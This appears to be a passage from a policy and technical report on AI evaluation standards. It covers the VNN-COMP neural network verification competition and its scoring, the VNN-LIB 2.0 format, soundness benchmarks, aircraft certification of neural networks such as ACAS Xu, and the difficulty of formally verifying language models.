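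The promise about outside testing is weaker. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already chooses its outside evaluators and sets the terms of their access could sign this without changing anything. The declaration also sets no deadlines and does not specify the standardised format, the part that would most improve comparability.

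The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. That count leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes the developer Sakana AI. The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak to be effective.

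Without Google and Meta, a shared repository would miss two of the largest developers. The US government's absence matters less for the companies, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed for themselves. But it leaves the government free to keep its own test results in a format that nobody else can read.

### When to write a standard

People who agree that red teaming needs standards still disagree about when to write them. The case for waiting is that the methods are immature. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, makes the same point about the science of measuring AI safety. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes its own account of industry methods as a snapshot because those methods are changing so quickly. A standard written around chatbots a few years ago might have required tests with thousands of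 single prompts but no tests of agents that read a malicious web page.

An outdated standard can be worse than none, because developers would spend their testing budget on whatever it required, even after attackers had moved on to other methods. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it presents as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI security. A fixed list of attacks fits badly with that approach. Attacks on AI models change within months, while aircraft software standards can go more than a decade between revisions.

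Those who want to move quickly on standards and rules point out that, for now, each company writes its own safety policy, so outsiders have to work out whether similar wording describes similar tests. At and after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish safety policies for their most advanced models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 companies had published one by December 2025. Lee Tiedrich, a professor writing on the OECD's AI policy site, argues in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026) that experts increasingly agree the weaknesses in AI evaluation need prompt attention. Tiedrich thinks better evaluation would let governments decide faster and with more confidence, whether or not they make testing compulsory.

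Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also calls for governments to set safety and robustness standards now, building on practices that industry has already developed. Microsoft can afford compliance more easily than a small rival can, and would benefit if the official standard resembled its own methods. But the proposal would also subject Microsoft's own most advanced models to a test that they could fail.

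The two sides are partly arguing about different parts of a standard, and some parts go out of date much faster than others. Lists of attacks may be out of date within months. The requirement to report the number of attempts, the attacker's access and the judge's error rate should last much longer, because readers need this information for any attack. Standards bodies could fix the reporting format now and update the attacks separately. ISO and IEC have left some room for this by planning the red-teaming text as a technical specification, a document type meant for subjects still in development.

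Developers could also keep full logs of their tests. If a better judge appears in two years, a laboratory could rescore the old answers and compare them with new ones. To test the old model against attacks invented later, someone would need to keep it available, because the logs would not show how it would respond.

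## The shared format and yearly competition for verifying neural networks

Red teams still have no common way to count attempts or judge answers, but researchers who verify neural networks have largely solved the equivalent problem. Since 2020 they have held a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), in which rival groups run their verifiers on the same networks, with the same specifications and time limits. The networks are far smaller than those behind chatbots, and most classify images or help control machines.

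### How a verifier works

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In the most common design, the unit passes on the sum if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A unit is called active when it passes on its sum and inactive when it outputs zero.

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

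- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

The property to prove is that y is never more than 3.

The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. The sum x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 2. The same goes for h2, so y lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 3, these bounds can't show whether y stays within the limit of 3. No input brings y near 4, because h1 reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and h2 reaches 2 only when x2 is −1. Interval bounds ignore that both units depend on the same x2.

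The verifier can do better by splitting the problem according to which units are active. In each case, y becomes a simple formula:

| h1 | h2 | y | Highest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2 × x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

Every input falls into one of these cases, and y is at most 2 in all of them, so the property holds.

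But the number of cases can double with each undecided unit, meaning one whose bounds allow both a positive and a negative sum. Ten undecided units can mean 2^10 = 1,024 cases, and 300 can mean about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. When a sum z lies between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never more than z/2 + 1. Applying this to both units gives y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. The x2 terms cancel, leaving y ≤ x1 + 2. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3, which proves the property without splitting. Researchers call this method linear bound propagation because the verifier carries straight-line formulas through the network instead of single numbers.

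If the property were that y is at most 2.5, the verifier would have to split, but it could still skip some cases. When h1 is inactive, y equals h2, which is at most 2, so the verifier doesn't need to split on h2. When h1 is active, the straight-line bound is still 3, so the verifier splits on h2 and gets a maximum of 2 both times, having checked three cases in total instead of four. Combining splitting and bounding this way is called branch and bound. In a large network, a good bound near the start can remove a very large number of later cases. Verifiers can also split the range of an input, which works well when there are only a few inputs.

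Many verifiers begin with a quick attack, in effect a small automated red team. If the property were that y is at most 1, the attack would soon find that x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give y = 2, and the verifier would not need to attempt a proof.

### Rules that rivals agreed on

To describe problems in a common way, competitors store networks in ONNX, a widely used file format, and write specifications in a language called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB query describes a failure. For the small network, the failure would be an input with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 that makes y more than 3. A verifier returns "unsat" if it has proved that no such input exists, or "sat" if it has found one, which it must supply as a counterexample.

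*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current rules. A task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related tasks. Both competitors and outsiders propose benchmarks. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out, and researchers at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon contributed control networks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the competing teams vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does.

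According to the VNN-COMP website, benchmark proposers must let the organisers generate tasks from a random seed, which makes it harder to prepare for particular tasks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that teams chose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets.

The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three equally priced types, including one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics chip, and one with 32 virtual processors and a graphics chip. Equal cost is a sensible standard because some methods need graphics chips and others can't use them.

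A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or running out of time scores zero. A tool therefore gains from guessing, on average, only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100, and the others are scored in proportion. A negative total counts as zero, so even a very faulty tool can lose no more than its score on that benchmark.

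Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report also entered tools in the competition. The team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proposed at least seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. These are conflicts of interest, but rivals can check for unfair treatment because the organisers publish the benchmarks, scoring programs and results. In 2026 they also published the evaluation platform, so teams can now rehearse the whole competition on their own servers, which saves the organisers money on rented machines. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing.

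### The 2026 results

Eleven teams from Australia, Britain, France, Germany, India and the United States entered 13 tools, up from seven ranked tools in 2025. The regular track had 3,373 tasks. The table shows results on that track for seven of the tools.

| Place | Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
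| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the tasks and also won the smaller extended track, again ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. As in 2025, the best tools combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound and ran on graphics chips.

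Vibecheck is the more surprising result because two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines mostly known techniques, though its developers think one part, a fast branch-and-bound solver, may be new. Its success suggests that a company or government that distrusts someone else's verifier could now build its own fairly quickly.

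SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that attacks the network, then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. On a benchmark of malware classifiers it solved 149 of 150 tasks, so that benchmark is no longer much use for comparing the best tools. On a harder image benchmark, CIFAR-100, it proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 tasks.

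Most of the wrong answers came from Agate, whose developer blames a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues count missing or invalid counterexamples together with false proofs, so a tool with a high total has not necessarily "proved" many false properties.

NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on a benchmark of small text classifiers. It solved 963 of the benchmark's tasks correctly, but the penalties for its errors reduced its score there to zero. If wrong answers had carried no penalty, it would have finished third overall.

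SobolBox, which came twelfth, samples inputs and then searches near those that gave the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it may answer "unsat", although its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of image generators, it answered 19 of 21 tasks correctly and two incorrectly, but scored zero.

These rankings partly reflect how well each team tuned its tool to each benchmark. The NNV team, for example, selects a different method depending on the task, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. An engineer with a new network should expect worse results than specialists get on a familiar benchmark. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include less tuning and benchmarks that stay the same from year to year to measure progress.

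### What VNN-LIB 2.0 repaired

The teams shared a specification language for years before anyone defined it exactly. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies four faults in the original version. It had no formal grammar, so developers wrote programs that accepted slightly different versions of the language. It could describe only one network with one input and one output. It gave no way to specify the type of number a verifier should use, such as 32-bit or 64-bit. It also had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a query into a mathematical problem, so nobody could formally prove that a verifier solves the problem that a file describes.

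Because of the restriction to one network, people who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into one file first. For a benchmark on power grids, people had to build the formulas for checking electrical constraints into the network, because VNN-LIB could not express sines and cosines. In both cases, they verified something other than what they would use. A proof about a modified network carries over to the original only if the modification was correct, which somebody has to check separately.

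Version 2.0 of the format lets a query refer to several networks, several inputs and outputs, and values inside a network. Users can also specify that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights. They can then ask whether a compressed network still behaves like the original, or whether raising one input can ever lower the output. A verifier can also reuse the bounds it computed for one copy of a network when it analyses another.

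ONNX was a harder problem because it has no formal semantics either and its developers keep changing it. A working group began to define part of it in 2024 but had announced no release date by 2026. Roy and colleagues dealt with this by listing the information VNN-LIB needs about any network format, such as which number types exist and what function a stored network computes. Each version of ONNX can then provide this information without requiring a new version of VNN-LIB. They wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant similar to Lean, to check that its parts are consistent. ONNX itself still lacks formal semantics, so the exact meaning of a query depends on an informal document.

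Adoption was fast. Matthew Daggitt, one of the developers, asked for comments in July 2025 on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, and announced the release that December. By July 2026 every regular benchmark had a version in the new language. Most tools could handle it and fell back on the old version when they did not recognize something. The developers helped by supplying free programs for reading the language, so teams did not have to write their own.

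### Why rounding makes answers disputable

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of each step, so the order of a calculation can change its answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an example in 64-bit arithmetic that rounds down. Computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2^53 + 1 and drops the 1. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and different chips and programs may add them in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

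Many verifiers ignore rounding and treat the network as an exact function of real numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that such proofs can fail on a real computer, and gave a method for constructing images that exploit the rounding errors. Someone who can also change a network's structure or weights can get a wrong result from CROWN, an earlier method that α,β-CROWN builds on. This is a serious weakness when verifying a rival's network, since the rival chose the weights.

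PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors. As a compromise for the other tools, VNN-LIB 2.0 lets whoever writes a query declare the numbers as "real", which explicitly permits a verifier to ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the answer may then be wrong for the network as it runs, but the recipient can at least see that someone accepted this risk.

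Rounding also affects counterexamples. The small network's true maximum is exactly 2, so the property "y is at most 2" holds. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the specification's limits. If x1 may be 1.00001 instead of 1, then y can reach 2.00002, which looks like a violation. One tool could prove the property, another could "refute" it, and both would count as correct.

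The 2026 rules closed this gap for inputs, which must now meet the specification exactly. The organisers run each supposed counterexample through a fixed version of the standard ONNX software. If the output clearly breaks the property, the counterexample is valid and any tool that answered "unsat" loses points. If the output breaks the property only when the organisers allow a margin of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but tools that answered "unsat" keep theirs. This makes the scoring repeatable but does not settle what the network would do on another machine, which Ladner and colleagues say no rule of this kind can do.

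### Benchmarks that catch unsound verifiers

Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to expose. The competition does not require a verifier that makes this claim, by answering "unsat", to supply a proof that a proof checker could confirm. The organisers can penalise the verifier only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the answer may be wrong even if none does. In 2023 the tool Marabou answered "unsat" on every task in a benchmark of image networks, and no competitor found a counterexample. The answers later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an outside program.

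In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tackled this by building networks with hidden counterexamples. They chose inputs near the edge of the permitted range and trained each network to mislabel them by a very small margin, while training it to label correctly any other inputs that an attack program found. They then searched for the hidden inputs with much stronger attacks, one using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and kept only those that every attack missed. This left 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. They mixed in ordinary tasks so that developers could not simply assume that every property was false.

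Any verifier that "proves" one of these false properties has a bug. Zhou and colleagues found bugs in three of the four tools they tested: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs on the same two networks because both relied on the auto_LiRPA software library. These networks average small patches of an image, and the library wrongly assumed that the patches never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases. Two companies or countries that get the same answer from different verifiers should therefore check whether the tools share code. Several of the 2026 entrants use the same commercial optimisation program, Gurobi, which Marabou's developers suspected of contributing to their own tool's unexplained errors.

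Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns each of 100 logic puzzles into a small network. Exactly 50 of the puzzles have a solution. In 2026, four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 100, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong.

The 2026 competition also included a new 60-task version of SoundnessBench, a benchmark that the α,β-CROWN team had proposed. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and 14 proofs, worth 590 points, but one wrong answer reduced its score to 440, behind Vibecheck's 530. It made no other errors in the regular track.

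In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks on a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, and it is still unresolved whether all of them are correct. α,β-CROWN reported 123, and no tool found a counterexample. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and Marabou's false proofs in 2023 were for the same type of network. The benchmark's proposers had already removed nearly all tasks for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that this makes it a poor test of soundness. ACT received full marks, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark to 61.5. The top two places would have been the same without ACT.

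Ladner and colleagues plan to explore scoring tools directly against the correct answers on benchmarks where those are known in advance. In the longer term, they aim to require a written proof for every "unsat" result. Some verifiers can already produce such proofs. If all of them did, a recipient could run a proof checker instead of trusting a competitor's verifier.

### How far the methods reach

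The largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties about it, and three other tools proved at least 15. These results are less impressive than the network's size suggests, because the properties cover only small changes to particular photographs, from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. When the permitted change is small enough, most units stay either active or inactive across all permitted changes, so the verifier has few cases to examine even in a large network.

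Other benchmarks allow equally small changes. In one, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The vision transformers have to give the same label when each colour value changes by up to 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. These transformers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers replaced one standard component to make proofs easier. Even so, α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of the 200 tasks within 100 seconds each.

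A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The ReLUSplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units. In another benchmark, the tools had to prove that a drone's controller is stable. The controller's network has just 275 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the properties. On three networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

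Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this has a drawback. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image networks this way for a new benchmark. He tested each with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier also proved that no permitted change to the image would change the network's label.

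| Image set and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

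The networks built to withstand changes of 8/255 mislabel more than 40% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The dataset has only ten categories, so these networks would be of little practical use.

Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 ran out of time, after about 35 days of computing. That is only 5%, but it can prevent a comparison between two networks. For the normal network in the first row of the table, the true share of images classified correctly under every permitted change lies between 66.0% and 72.6%, depending on how the unfinished tasks would turn out. For the wide network in the next row, it lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, so either network could be more robust. A customer who compared only the certified accuracies would choose the normal network, perhaps only because it is easier to verify.

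The most useful proofs so far concern control networks with few inputs. For an image, a proof covers tiny changes to one picture, but a controller may have only two to six inputs, such as position and speed, so a verifier can sometimes cover every combination of them within set limits. The benchmark from Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon has 12 tasks of this kind, which concern whether a system that starts in a safe state will always stay in one. Three tools solved all 12, proving at most six of the properties and finding counterexamples to the rest.

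Such a proof also depends on a mathematical description of the machine that the network controls. In the drone benchmark, this description is a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion. If the approximation is poor, the real drone may become unstable even though the proof is valid.

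## Formal evidence in aircraft certification

One long-standing benchmark in the verification competition comes from aviation, where American and European regulators already accept formal proofs as evidence that conventional software is safe. They have found it much harder to agree on what evidence to accept for neural networks.

### How a proof can replace a test

An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has approved its design. Both agencies accept the same standard for onboard software, known as DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. The standard ranks software by the harm a failure could cause, from level A (a crash) down to level D (a minor effect). Developers write requirements, trace each one to the code that fulfils it, and test the code against the requirements.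 At the higher levels, they must also show that their tests have run every part of the code.

A supplement on formal methods, DO-333 (ED-216 in Europe), lets developers use proofs for some of the evidence that certification requires. Suppose a program must never turn the rudder by more than 5 degrees at high speed. A tester would try selected speeds and pilot commands, including extreme ones, while a proof could cover every combination. The developer has to state all the proof's assumptions and show that the proof method is sound and that a proof about the source code still holds for the compiled program. Developers still have to run some tests on the real hardware, because the proof assumes that the processor works as described.

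Collins Aerospace (2019), which makes aircraft electronics, told its engineers that formal methods could eliminate "some, but not all" testing. It said the real reason to use them was to save money, since they automate tedious checks and catch mistakes before they become expensive to fix.

### How regulators recognise each other's approvals

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* how the common standard supports cooperation. An international committee writes the standard, and each authority then adopts it in its own guidance. A safety agreement between the United States and the European Union lets each side rely on the other's findings instead of repeating all the work.

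Aviation regulators do not automatically accept each other's certifications. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, EASA carried out its own review and let the type fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA. When a regulator does accept another's certification, it mostly relies on the other's judgment, which it can do because it knows what evidence the standard required. This differs from sharing a proof, which anyone can recheck. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA announced regular leadership reviews of certification, flight deck automation and data sharing (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

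### Forty-five small networks instead of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones that advises them to turn when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. As an experiment, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes.

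Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A network has 300 hidden units and, according to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), about 13,000 parameters.

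Engineers had previously tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not rule out bad advice at points between the tested ones. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier of the same name and used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The table shows six of these properties, and each running time is the total for all the networks on which the verifier reached an answer.

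| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held for 41, 4 ran out of time | 4.6 days |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all | 7.8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Held | 5.4 hours |
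| If the other aircraft is far enough away, the network advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 2.1 days |
| If the aircraft are well separated in height, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| If they are well separated in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11.1 hours |

Reluplex answered all eight of the much simpler questions about two of the networks, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each. None of the five general-purpose programs in the comparison answered more than three, even with four hours for each question.

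These times are out of date. *NNV* (2020) reports that the tool NNV checked the property about an aircraft directly ahead 547 times as fast as Reluplex with an approximate method, and about 21 times as fast with an exact one. A shared format prevents confusion over terms such as "SAT", which meant that a network was safe in the NNV results but that the property failed in the Reluplex results.

The 2026 competition still used the ACAS Xu networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the time limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours, which leaves about two minutes for each of the 186 ACAS Xu tasks. Faster hardware and better methods each account for part of the difference from 2017. Engineers no longer need to write a verifier to do this work. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows users of its commercial software how to check the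 property that took Reluplex more than two days.

Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. Its developers limited the rounding errors but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. An applicant seeking credit for such a result under DO-333 would therefore have had more to justify.

### From the network to the aircraft

The property about an aircraft directly ahead is much narrower than a guarantee against head-on collisions. It applies only when the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds, they would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn changes an aircraft's heading by only 3 degrees per second, so correct advice would come far too late. The proof shows that the networks detect an extreme danger, but it does not cover their advice at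 5,000 feet, when a turn could still help.

When a network fails a property, the property may be at fault. One of the ten properties stated that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. They may well have been right, but a developer seeking approval would have to convince the regulator that the requirement was mistaken before dropping it.

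Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them. As the aircraft turns, its position relative to the other aircraft changes, and the networks receive new inputs and advise again. Checking this cycle is called closed-loop verification. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) did this by working backwards from collisions to see whether the networks' advice could lead to them. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly, and another that flew straight, it found encounters that ended in collisions. The result applies to the early experimental networks and not to the original table, but it shows that networks can satisfy many separate properties and still fail at their main task.

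Tools for closed-loop verification have their own yearly competition. The 2026 competition had four tools and 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*) and was much smaller than the contest for networks alone. Even a closed-loop proof depends on assumptions about the sensors. If a radar reports 9,000 feet when the true distance is 3,000, the network may give the advice its specification requires and the aircraft may still collide. Engineers have to deal with that risk separately, for example by adding a second sensor.

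### EASA and Collins try proofs on a learned component

EASA has also studied formal methods with a manufacturer, Collins. In the ForMuLA project, which they reported on in April 2023, they worked on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so an error would be less dangerous than bad advice in flight.

According to EASA, the project showed that formal methods can help check the stability, robustness and intended behaviour that EASA expects of learned components. For a component that estimates a bearing's remaining life, intended behaviour could mean that the estimate never rises as the measured wear gets worse. The project also used statistical methods. It concluded that formal tools need to scale better before they can handle networks with many inputs.

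The partners had different interests. Collins Aerospace (2023) listed among its goals "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area", and a company that already has the tools gains if regulators accept the tools' results. But EASA did not recommend any particular tool, and it passed the findings to MLEAP, a larger research project with other partners. According to EASA, MLEAP chose three test cases: ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and the inspection of aircraft from images. MLEAP's results support EASA's work on new rules.

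### The unfinished standard for machine learning

DO-178C does not suit neural networks well. Its coverage measures show whether tests have missed part of a program, but almost any input runs every part of a typical network. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. Engineers also cannot trace a requirement to particular weights as they can to lines of code.

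In 2019 two standards organisations, the American SAE International and the European EUROCAE, set up a joint group to write a standard for machine learning. The standard is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The group opened a draft for comment in August 2025 and then planned to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). As of early December 2026 it is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives 31 December as the target date.

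The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the group has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA has set a similar limit for its first approvals and will accept only networks trained on labelled examples before use. These limits would probably exclude collision-avoidance networks, even though researchers have studied one set of them, the ACAS Xu networks, for almost a decade.

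The two regulators also disagree about the approach. EASA wants general guidance before it approves applications, while the FAA wants to learn from individual projects. In one of these projects, Collins used a small network to suggest the best cruising altitude to pilots. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence was needed without much risk. The FAA agreed to a method of approval based on test results and descriptions of the network and its training.

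The FAA objects that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on how the finished network performs. Formal proofs could help because they apply to the finished network, however it was built. If the regulators do not agree, manufacturers may have to certify the same network twice under different rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. Their employers would pay that cost and so have an interest in a common process.

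EASA's own rules are not final either. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not responded to them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA also published draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on operations where a human may not be present. It asked for comments by 12 August (EASA, 2026).

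EASA (2026) advised Asian and Pacific regulators to develop common questions, terms and expectations about evidence instead of copying one set of rules. A regulator might ask, for example, what a system should not be used for, or how the operator will notice if the system's performance declines. Countries could share such questions now, before the detailed standard is finished.

### What aviation has that general-purpose AI lacks

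The networks in these aviation projects are small enough for verifiers to handle. Llama 3.1 405B, the language model that three government institutes tested in 2024, has about 30 million times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. Better verifiers may make size less of an obstacle, as they have for ACAS Xu since 2017.

A greater difficulty is specifying which inputs to cover. Aviation inputs are measurements, so an engineer can specify all distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, and a colleague in another country will understand exactly the same set. Nobody has an equally exact description of all requests for help with a biological weapon, because users can phrase them in countless ways and in any language.

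Aviation authorities also agree on the main hazards, such as collisions, and rank them by severity. For general-purpose AI, there is similar agreement on some extreme harms, such as help with making nerve agents, but much less on everyday cases, such as copying a poem whose copyright has expired only in some countries.

An aviation regulator can refuse approval, so a manufacturer has to produce evidence before it can sell an aircraft. Most governments have no such power over general-purpose models, and even the EU, which can fine developers, does not approve each model before release. Mutual recognition saves an aircraft manufacturer from having to certify the same design twice, but developers of general-purpose AI will not have this commercial reason to want it unless legislators require approval before release.

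## Formal guarantees for language models and their safety filters

Most of the methods that work on small networks, such as aircraft networks that take a few measurements as input, fail on language models, which take text. A language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A computer that had tested a trillion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^30 of them.

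The number of possible inputs is only part of the difficulty. The ACAS Xu networks also have too many inputs to test individually, but verifiers can handle them by bounding the networks' outputs across whole ranges of measurements. Text has no such ranges. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas a slightly altered photograph still shows the same thing. Differently worded sentences can also mean the same thing, as Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification* with the example of "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?"

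A language model's output is also harder to describe than a classifier's. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random, adds it to the text and repeats. A verifier therefore has to cover a huge number of possible answers to the same prompt. Finally, a proof needs an exact property, and nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". Researchers instead use a rule that a program can check, such as a list of forbidden words, and any mistakes in that rule carry over to their proofs.

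### Boxes around sentences

The benchmark safeNLP first appeared in the yearly verification contest in 2024, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). It tests verifiers on two small text classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. Such classifiers could screen messages before they reach a larger system.

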